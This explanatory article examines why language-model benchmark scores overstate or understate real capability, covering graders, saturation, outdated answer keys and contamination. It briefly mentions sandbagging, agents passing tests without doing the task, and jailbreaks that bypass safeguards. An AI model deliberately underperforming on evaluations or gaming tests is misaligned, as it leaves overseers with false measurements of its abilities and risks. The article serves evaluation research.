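# The gap between measured and real capability in language models, and how it grows unnoticed

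## What is the difference between nominal and actual capability?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, describe what a new model can do largely by publishing its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school maths problems, law exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring the answers. Buyers, regulators and researchers then treat the scores as a description of the model, but the scores can overstate or understate what it can do.

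The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory, agreeing with a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so anyone comparing them on scores alone would have had little sign that the warmer models made more of these errors.

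The nominal capability of a model is what people take it to be able to do on the strength of reported test results. Its actual capability is what it can do, or does do, outside the test. The capability gap is the difference between them, with its sign kept:

capability gap = nominal capability − actual capability

The gap is positive when tests overstate a model's capability and negative when they understate it. Calculating it requires nominal and actual capability to be on the same scale, such as the share of a certain kind of job that the model completes acceptably. Often nobody has measured actual capability on that scale, so people have to argue about the sign of the gap from indirect evidence. For example, the warm models must have a larger gap than their more reliable counterparts on any scale where those errors count, but the comparison does not give the size of either gap.

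### Three meanings of "actual"

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time per answer. Actual capability can mean the best a model does after extensive elicitation. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to measure this, because a determined attacker will put in the same kind of work.

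Actual capability can also mean a model's average performance on all the work people really give it, including vague requests and tasks with missing files. A company deciding how much work to give the model cares about this average, or at least the average for its own kind of work.

Actual capability can also mean what an ordinary user gets with the default settings, no practice in writing prompts and perhaps no way of spotting a wrong answer. This can be well below the average across all use, since firms with skilled engineers and carefully built software may account for much of the traffic. It also depends on how the user works with the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model did together.

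A hypothetical example shows how much nominal and actual capability can differ. Suppose a model repairs 70% of the faults in a software benchmark. Specialists who spend a month on prompts and tools raise its success rate to 85% on faults of the same kind. The model produces an acceptable repair for 55% of everyday requests, and a hobbyist working alone gets one 40% of the time.

| Meaning of "actual" | Success rate | Gap (70% minus this rate) |
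|---|---|---|
| Best performance, well elicited | 85% | −15 points |
| Average in real use | 55% | +15 points |
| What an ordinary user gets | 40% | +30 points |

The published score of 70% is too low for someone worried about what the model could do in expert hands, and too high for a manager who plans to shrink the repair team.

The specialists' 85% is also only a lower bound, so the true gap against the best possible performance may be wider than −15 points. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), a post from an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, points out that evaluators have no principled way to state how hard they tried, and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing it. Apollo compares the problem to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers look for such prompts before release, but users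 have still found working ones within hours or days of almost every recent launch. A few testers with limited time can't try as many prompts as all the users can.

### A named model and "AI"

A capability claim can also be about either a named model or "AI" in general. A named model normally keeps the same weights (the internal numbers set by training) after release, so a sound result from March still holds for it in December. What "AI" refers to changes as new models arrive. Bengio and colleagues report that coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The claim "AI cannot do half-hour programming tasks" therefore went from roughly true to false in a year, even if no individual model changed. "Frontier model" also refers to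 different systems over time, because it means one of the most capable models available at a given date.

A model's capability can change even when its name does not. Many recent models do better when they have more computing power to work through a problem before answering, so the best performance of an unchanged model can rise as people learn to use it. The model itself may also change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes looking things up from continual learning. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file does not change its weights, whereas a system that learns continually changes them as it works. The product name of a continually learning system would no longer guarantee that the version in use is the one that was tested.

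### How a test yields a number

A model's published score also depends on the tasks, the harness, the grader and how the results are averaged. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, is a good example, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also uses.

The tasks are the word problems, a small sample of those that someone could have written. The harness is the software that gives the model prompts and tools and limits its time and retries. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator. A tester who leaves it out may get a different score from the same model, even though the model's reasoning is no different. Bean and colleagues propose letting the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that the score doesn't depend on whether the model has a calculator.

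The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. For GSM8K, it is a program that checks whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. Exact matching takes little computation and is consistent, and Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of their scoring. But it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and if the stored answer is wrong, it marks every correct answer as wrong.

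The score is the average of the individual verdicts. If a model gets 70% of 200 problems right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Another model that scores 73% may be no better. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

That interval covers only the chance variation in which problems of the same kind were drawn. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines what a finite test can establish about a whole family of tasks. It defines a task *t* as a distribution *Q* over items (individual questions or situations) and a judge *φ*. The tester draws an item *I* from *Q*, the model *f* produces an output *O*, and the judge returns a result *L* = *φ*(*I*, *O*), for example 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an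 error. The model's risk on that task, *μ*(*f*), is the expected value of *L*. A capability is a summary of how the model responds across every task in the family, such as the full list of risks or the worst one. A benchmark supplies only a handful of observed *L*s, and anything beyond them has to be inferred.

How much a tester can infer from a score depends on the claim. If the tester draws items at random from the setting that matters, the sample average estimates the model's average performance there, however the model works internally. Covering *m* settings that have nothing in common, each to within an error *ε*, takes a number of test items proportional to *m*/*ε*². Fifty unrelated workplaces therefore need about fifty times as many items as one, though overlap between them reduces the number. A claim that the model is right in every case is much harder to support, because all the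 errors may be on inputs nobody tested. Suppose a task has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a model fails on a million of them. A tester drawing inputs at random would need around 1.1 million tries, on average, to see the first failure. Wu and colleagues prove that for broad classes of models, choosing questions more cleverly does not avoid this problem. The proof is about the worst case, and real models may well fail in more regular patterns, but a tester needs evidence of that regularity from something other than the score.

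A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that many had quickly become saturated.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It lets a model correctly answer questions from memory that it could not otherwise solve. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of contamination.

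The time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the longest tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The result depends heavily on the rate chosen. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered up to late 2025, the strongest systems had a horizon in software work of just over two hours at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. Newer models have since reached longer horizons.

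The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks lets researchers compare models that weren't all evaluated on the same ones, and scores on the index can keep rising after any one benchmark has saturated.

### Whether a test measures the ability it names

A benchmark can have error-free answers and a careful harness and still not measure the ability it is named for. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For example, they credit a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning. Psychologists faced this problem long ago because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. Since a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach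 and Paul Meehl, they have discussed it as construct validity. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the ability it names.

To find that evidence, researchers can check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity), whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity), and whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability but not with tests of different ones (convergent and discriminant validity). The American mathematics exam AIME, which many benchmarks borrow from, shows how a test can fall short on content validity. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers, which language models struggle with.

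Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review the 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample came from academic conferences, which leaves out many of the tests that companies build for themselves. These limitations don't easily explain the overall pattern, though. The review found GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but citing it as evidence of logical reasoning in general is problematic.

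Kearns, who also worked on that review, suggests that combining many flawed mathematics tests should give a better estimate than any one of them. This works if the tests' errors point in different directions, but if contamination has raised scores on every mathematics benchmark, the combined estimate will be inflated too. Kearns also finds that standard statistical methods for extracting a common ability from many scores tend to produce a proxy for model size, and proposes a method that accounts for size separately. Its predictions on held-out tests were more accurate than those of an existing approach, so the problem looks at least partly tractable.

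### "Evaluation gap" and "evals gap"

The established term "evaluation gap" overlaps only partly with the capability gap. Bengio and colleagues use it in their 2026 report to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Under this definition, the gap can be positive or negative. In their chapter on capabilities, the term tends to mean overstatement, with test results that often seem to exceed practical utility. That is a positive capability gap measured against average use. Their chapter on risk management uses the term more broadly, to cover poor measurement of how models tend to behave as well as of what they can do. The problems listed there include sandbagging, in which a model does worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, producing a negative gap against the best it can do. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*,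 a post on the OECD's AI policy site, adopts the report's term to mean that tests fail to anticipate real-world performance.

Apollo Research uses "evals gap" to mean something else: a shortage of safety evaluations of frontier models relative to the decisions that depend on them. Apollo worries that the "quality and quantity of evals required to make rigorous safety statements" may exceed those of the evals that exist. In 2024, for example, it noted that the EU's AI Act attached a legal classification to "high impact capabilities" without yet specifying them, so evaluators had to guess what to test for. Apollo also judges that existing tests cover too few threats, based on conversations with developers, government bodies and other testers that it says were not structured interviews.

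Confusingly, Apollo uses "evals gap" as short for "evaluation gap", so the longer phrase can mean either a gap between scores and real capability or a lack of tests. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report was closer to Apollo's concern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, quotes a passage from it that refers to an evaluation gap "for safety" and calls risk assessment methods immature. The distinction matters because money and staff, both of which Apollo asks for, can fill a shortage of tests. They reduce the capability gap only if the new tests are better, since adding benchmarks that all reward the same shortcut would leave that gap unchanged.

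## How can an old benchmark make a model look weaker than it is?

A benchmark's questions, stored answers and scoring rules stay fixed after publication, while models improve and the world changes. A benchmark that once measured models fairly can therefore come to understate them, which makes the capability gap negative. This can happen because the questions become too easy to show further progress, the grader makes more mistakes than the model does, or some stored answers are no longer true. In the first case, actual capability here means the best a well-elicited model can do. In the other two, it means the share of the benchmark's questions that the model really gets right.

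### Scores near the ceiling

A score of 98% may accurately describe a model's performance on the test's questions, but it is poor evidence of how the model would do on harder ones. A far better model could score only two points higher.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that exam designers use, gives a way to work out how much information a test loses as it becomes too easy. In the simplest version each question has a difficulty *b*, each model has an ability *θ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

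p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

With *n* questions of similar difficulty, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where *p* is the model's chance of answering each question correctly. On 100 questions, the error is 0.20 for a model that gets half right and 0.71 for a model that gets 98% right. To measure the second model as precisely as the first, a tester would need nearly 13 times as many questions of the same difficulty. Adding harder questions would achieve this with fewer questions, provided someone can write and check them.

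METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem with its time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. This works well when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. But only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so nearly all the data for the strongest models come from tasks shorter than their horizons.

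This made the estimates much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated and added that the longest tasks more often rely on guesses, instead of measurements, of how long a human takes.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

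The best estimate is that Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days, and perhaps on much longer ones. The true figure could also be lower than 16 hours, because the confidence interval starts at 8.5. The estimate can't show how far Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6, because the interval for Opus 4.6 contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview.

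Other cautions apply to every model on the chart. The 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. The 50% averages very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

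*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, tries to estimate a time horizon above the benchmark's ceiling. It extrapolates from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That estimate is well outside METR's interval, and METR's tasks could hardly confirm or refute it.

A time horizon that understates what a model can do on clean software tasks can still overstate what it can do in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures don't contradict METR's, because they cover different models and different work, but they are a reason not to apply METR's "at least 16 hours" to a research team's tasks.

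Even below the ceiling, equal proportional increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as test makers add longer tasks.

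METR has since lengthened its tasks in this way. In November 2026 it published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued on their exponential trend, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The drawback of raising the ceiling this way is that a program can't mark such work, so the score depends on how good the human graders are.

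### Graders that reject correct answers

Graders make mistakes on simple questions too, and the damage grows as models improve. Let *p* be the share of questions a model truly gets right, *r* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones.

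| True success rate | Observed score | Gap (points) | Recorded failures that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | +0.8 | 1% |
| 50% | 46.0% | −4.0 | 9% |
| 95% | 85.6% | −9.4 | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | −9.9 | 91% |
| 100% | 90.0% | −10.0 | 100% |

When a model's true success rate improves from 95% to 99%, its failures fall fivefold, but its score rises by only 3.5 points. A buyer who sees the new score, 89.1%, would reasonably assume that the model fails one time in nine, when it fails one time in a hundred. The same grader slightly overstates a weak model's success rate. With these error rates, the score switches from too high to too low at a true success rate of a/(r + a), or about 17%, where r is the share of correct answers the grader rejects and a is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A benchmark can therefore overstate models at first and understate them later,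 even if the grader never changes.

The improvement can also become hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose each model answers its own random sample of 200 questions. With a perfect grader, the difference between 95% and 99% would be about 2.4 standard errors, enough for most researchers to take seriously. With the faulty grader, it is about one standard error, which they would normally dismiss as noise.

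If testers know *r* and *a*, they can undo the distortion:

p = (observed score − a) / (1 − r − a)

Somebody has to re-mark a sample of answers by hand to estimate the two rates. The sample must be large when the score is near the ceiling, because a small error in *r* then causes a large relative error in the model's estimated failure rate. For example, if the observed score is 89.1% and the tester estimates *r* at 10% when it is really 9%, the tester would calculate a failure rate of 1%, but the real rate is 2.1%.

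The formula is simplified in that it treats *r* and *a* as the same for every question and model. A wrong stored answer, for example, affects only its own question. Such errors may also be more common in hard questions, since few people can check the answers.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level ones in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

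According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new 12 June version of the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, which left 338. Experts had already vetted these problems, so the initial review was clearly not enough to catch the errors.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores went up across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore decent for comparing models but poor for measuring how good each one was. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

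Estimating how much of an individual model's rise came from the correction is harder. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The first score is about 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. If the model had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had at most 29 of the 41 private problems that remained, or 71%. So either it solved nearly every corrected problem, or something else contributed, such as different test settings or chance variation between runs. The figures are also second-hand, and crediting the whole jump to better answer keys would be unwise.

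Epoch AI made an earlier repair in January 2026, after finding errors that affected two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one problem was wrong, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other problem was misstated. Epoch reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. With 48 private problems, each correction added about two points, and only to the scores of the strongest models. The errors hadn't lowered weaker models' scores because those models couldn't solve the problems in either form.

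Epoch's notes on individual models also describe failures unrelated to the model's mathematical ability. When Epoch ran xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts, and the scoring program generally marked such attempts wrong.

Audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, found that its automatic tests also rejected correct solutions. Correcting FrontierMath removed one source of understatement, but it also brought scores closer to the maximum, where a benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, leaving only about five private problems unsolved, so a better model could raise the score only slightly.

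### Answer keys that the world has overtaken

Some answers in a benchmark's answer key are correct when it is published but become wrong later. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country. India now has the largest population, but a model that answers "India" is marked wrong, while a model with older knowledge that answers "China" is marked right. In the formula, an outdated key raises *r* for the model with newer knowledge and *a* for the one with older knowledge.

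Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the effect on five popular factual benchmarks and eight models. An earlier version of the study, *Time Waits for No Benchmark*, used ten models and also found significant misalignment. The researchers picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change, and used a web search pipeline in July 2025 to find the current answers. They then calculated three scores over those questions:

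- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions on which the benchmark's key disagrees with the current answer.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of the model's answers that match current facts minus the share that match the key. It is positive when the key understates the model.

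The drift score ranged from 24% on Natural Questions to 64% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The misleading rate ranged from about 8% to 24%, and 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. BoolQ is the clearest example of how an outdated answer key affects a comparison. The percentages below cover only its time-sensitive questions.

| Model | Matches the key | Matches current facts | Temporal Alignment Gap |
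|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3% | 77.8% | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1% | 63.8% | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 57.6% | −12.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen2.5-14B by 11 points when scored against the old benchmark's answer key, but loses by 6 when scored against current facts. GPT-4o-mini leads Llama-3.1-8B by only 3 points on the answer key, but by 20 on current facts. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B came out in the same month, so a model's release date doesn't reliably show how recent its knowledge is.

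The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because most questions have answers that don't change. Time-sensitive questions make up 14% of BoolQ, so the 17 points that the outdated answer key takes off GPT-4o-mini's lead on those questions come to about 2.3 points on the full set. In TriviaQA they make up 2%, so outdated answers can have very little effect on the overall score.

Some of the study's numbers also need care. The 64% drift score for BoolQ doesn't fit the other results. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched current facts on 77.8% of the questions, including 17.1% where they were marked wrong against the key. On the other 60.7%, the model's answer, the key and the current answer all agreed, so the key can have been out of date on at most 39% of the questions. On Natural Questions, the published figures would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every outdated question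 but to only about one in six of the others. A more likely explanation is that the language model used to compare the answers sometimes failed to recognise a match, which would be a grading error of the kind described above.

The "current" answers are imperfect as well. Human reviewers found about 90% of a sample to be accurate, and GPT-4o-mini helped extract some of the answers, which may have raised its own score. All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without web search. The percentages therefore don't apply to current frontier models, but an old answer key still lowers a model's score more the more up to date the model is.

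BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and including the passages reversed the result for the better-informed models. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap went from +4.4 to −14.9. Jiang and colleagues conclude that old passages lead models back towards obsolete facts. But models are supposed to answer from the passage in a reading test, so this result is weaker evidence of a fault in either the model or the answer key.

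### Why a full test cannot rule out danger

The ceiling matters most in safety testing, because developers and governments often test a model to rule out a dangerous ability. The argument is roughly that any model able to break into a well-defended network could also solve standard hacking exercises, so a model that fails the exercises can't break into the network. This only holds if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Once a model solves the exercises, the argument can't be used to rule out the danger. Solving them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, since real networks have defenders and complications that the exercises leave out.

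Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. A model with the skill would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the new model fails, the probability that it has the skill drops to about 1.4%. A few years later, models without the skill have improved and also pass 95% of the time. If the evaluators start from the same 20% estimate for a newer model, the estimate stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails, because models with and without the skill now pass equally often.

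Public cyber tests seem to have roughly reached saturation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, relays an Axios report that models such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have outpaced the older benchmarks, which set scripted hacking challenges or ask a model to find old bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin's business is testing AI systems, so it has an interest in calling the free alternatives useless, but at the time of the report US federal agencies also faced a 1 August 2026 deadline for their own classified benchmarking process.

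A developer can replace a saturated test with much longer tasks, but it usually has very few of them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's own tests of the model, includes three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model completed two. Two successes out of three give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true success rate. The result disproves the claim that the model cannot do such work at all, but three tasks are far too few for a safety team to estimate how often it would succeed.

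Evaluators can also look for signs of a capability outside the tests. Epoch AI tracks publicly reported software vulnerabilities and found a sharp rise in serious ones around late March 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of partners access to Mythos Preview. The timing alone doesn't prove that the model caused the rise. Researchers writing for Epoch judged from the public evidence that the model was a big jump in exploiting vulnerabilities, but they couldn't tell whether it was ahead of the trend in finding them. Such evidence also arrives only once people outside the company are using the model, too late to inform the decision to give them access.

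## How can an old benchmark make a model look stronger than it is?

Benchmark scores can also be higher than a model's actual capability, which makes the capability gap positive. Actual capability here means the model's average performance, without cheating, on new tasks of the kind the benchmark represents. A model may have seen the questions during training, or trained on so many similar tasks that it does better on the test than on other work. Its developer may publish only the best of many results. An AI agent may find a way to pass without doing the task.

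### Questions in the training data

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, including pages that contain benchmark questions and their answers. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more time people have had to copy, translate and discuss it.

Developers can search their training data for passages that match a benchmark and remove them, but simple matching misses a lot. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on a family of Nvidia models, lists examples that the developers removed from their data. Some were problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, translated into Chinese. A few of these asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The translated problems shared almost no strings of words with the benchmark but would still have taught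 the model the answers.

Researchers outside the company that trained a model usually can't search its training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. They can check whether it reproduces test text that wasn't in the prompt, compare its results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, or compare its scores on old questions and closely matched new ones.

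In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked whether four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, would reproduce benchmark text. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test question as leaked if it was not in the prompt but the model wrote it out in full, with its options and the benchmark's answer.

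Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and for 80% of GSM8K. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and 0.8%. ERNIE and one other model also copied a typo, "examble", from HumanEval, which is hard to explain unless they trained on the text.

To measure the effect of the leaks, Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the averages. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This penalty is probably too harsh, since ERNIE could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. If it could have earned about 70% of its lost points that way, it would still have ranked first, even against the other models' original scores.

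The penalty can also be too mild. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval plus more tests, but only 6% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, probably because its stored solutions are worded differently and the rule required an exact match.

An agent may also have learned about the hidden tests that grade its work. Qin and colleagues describe an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model. They tested it on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. In 23% of attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues repeated the check, they found possible cases on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

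One of Schaeffer and Räuker's examples is weak evidence. The model listed the four vocal ranges that the tests for a harmony exercise check, but it could have learned them from textbooks, which give standard ranges for choir voices. Their other finding, that the model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, is stronger evidence.

Researchers can also give a model the first part of a question and see whether it completes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%, without seeing the whole question. Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly.

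Some endings are easy to guess, though. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tried the same check on the 2026 AIME exam, which is newer than all seven models in the study. With 80% of each problem in the prompt, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". With 60% in the prompt, they completed none, so guessing is unlikely to explain the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

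The check can also miss contamination. One DeepSeek model, built by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 exactly. Anand suggests that the extra training may have removed the word-for-word recall but not the advantage on the test, although the study can't confirm this.

When Wu and colleagues put 60% of each problem in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME exam, which took place before the model's release. It completed none of the 30 from 2025, and none of 100 problems from a May 2025 edition of another benchmark, LiveMathBench. If the model were simply good at guessing how problems end, its score should not have dropped this way. But questions from a later exam aren't always new, and Anand notes that other researchers found similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems that had been online before the contest.

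This contamination seems to have misled researchers about training methods as well. Earlier studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of contamination.

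Comparing a model's scores on old questions and closely matched new ones measures the effect more directly. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new questions in the style of GSM8K. A more recent test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

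Leaked solutions are a less likely explanation here because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and kept the solutions out of the public projects the tasks concern. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models had become too closely fitted to the benchmark, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model older than DeepSWE would help tell these explanations apart, because such a model could not have been fitted to the original tasks.

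### Training on tasks like the test

A model can do unusually well on a test without having seen any of its questions. Turning a task into a benchmark means specifying it precisely and, usually, writing a program that checks the result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that these steps also make the task easy to train on.

Reinforcement learning, like a benchmark, needs tasks and a program that scores attempts at them. The model attempts a task many times, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A benchmark task already includes such a program, and a developer can produce thousands of similar tasks. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a training platform.

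Keeping some questions private stops a model from memorising their answers, but the model can still be trained on public questions of the same form. Suppose this training raises its success rate from 60% to 85% on tasks in the benchmark's format, but only from 50% to 55% on everyday work. The model would also score about 85% on the private questions, because they are a fair sample of tasks in that format. The capability gap would have grown from 10 points to 30 even though no private questions had leaked. Replacing the questions every month would not help if the new ones had the same form.

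In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how training on data from Chatbot Arena affects a model's scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data, raising the share that came from Chatbot Arena from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

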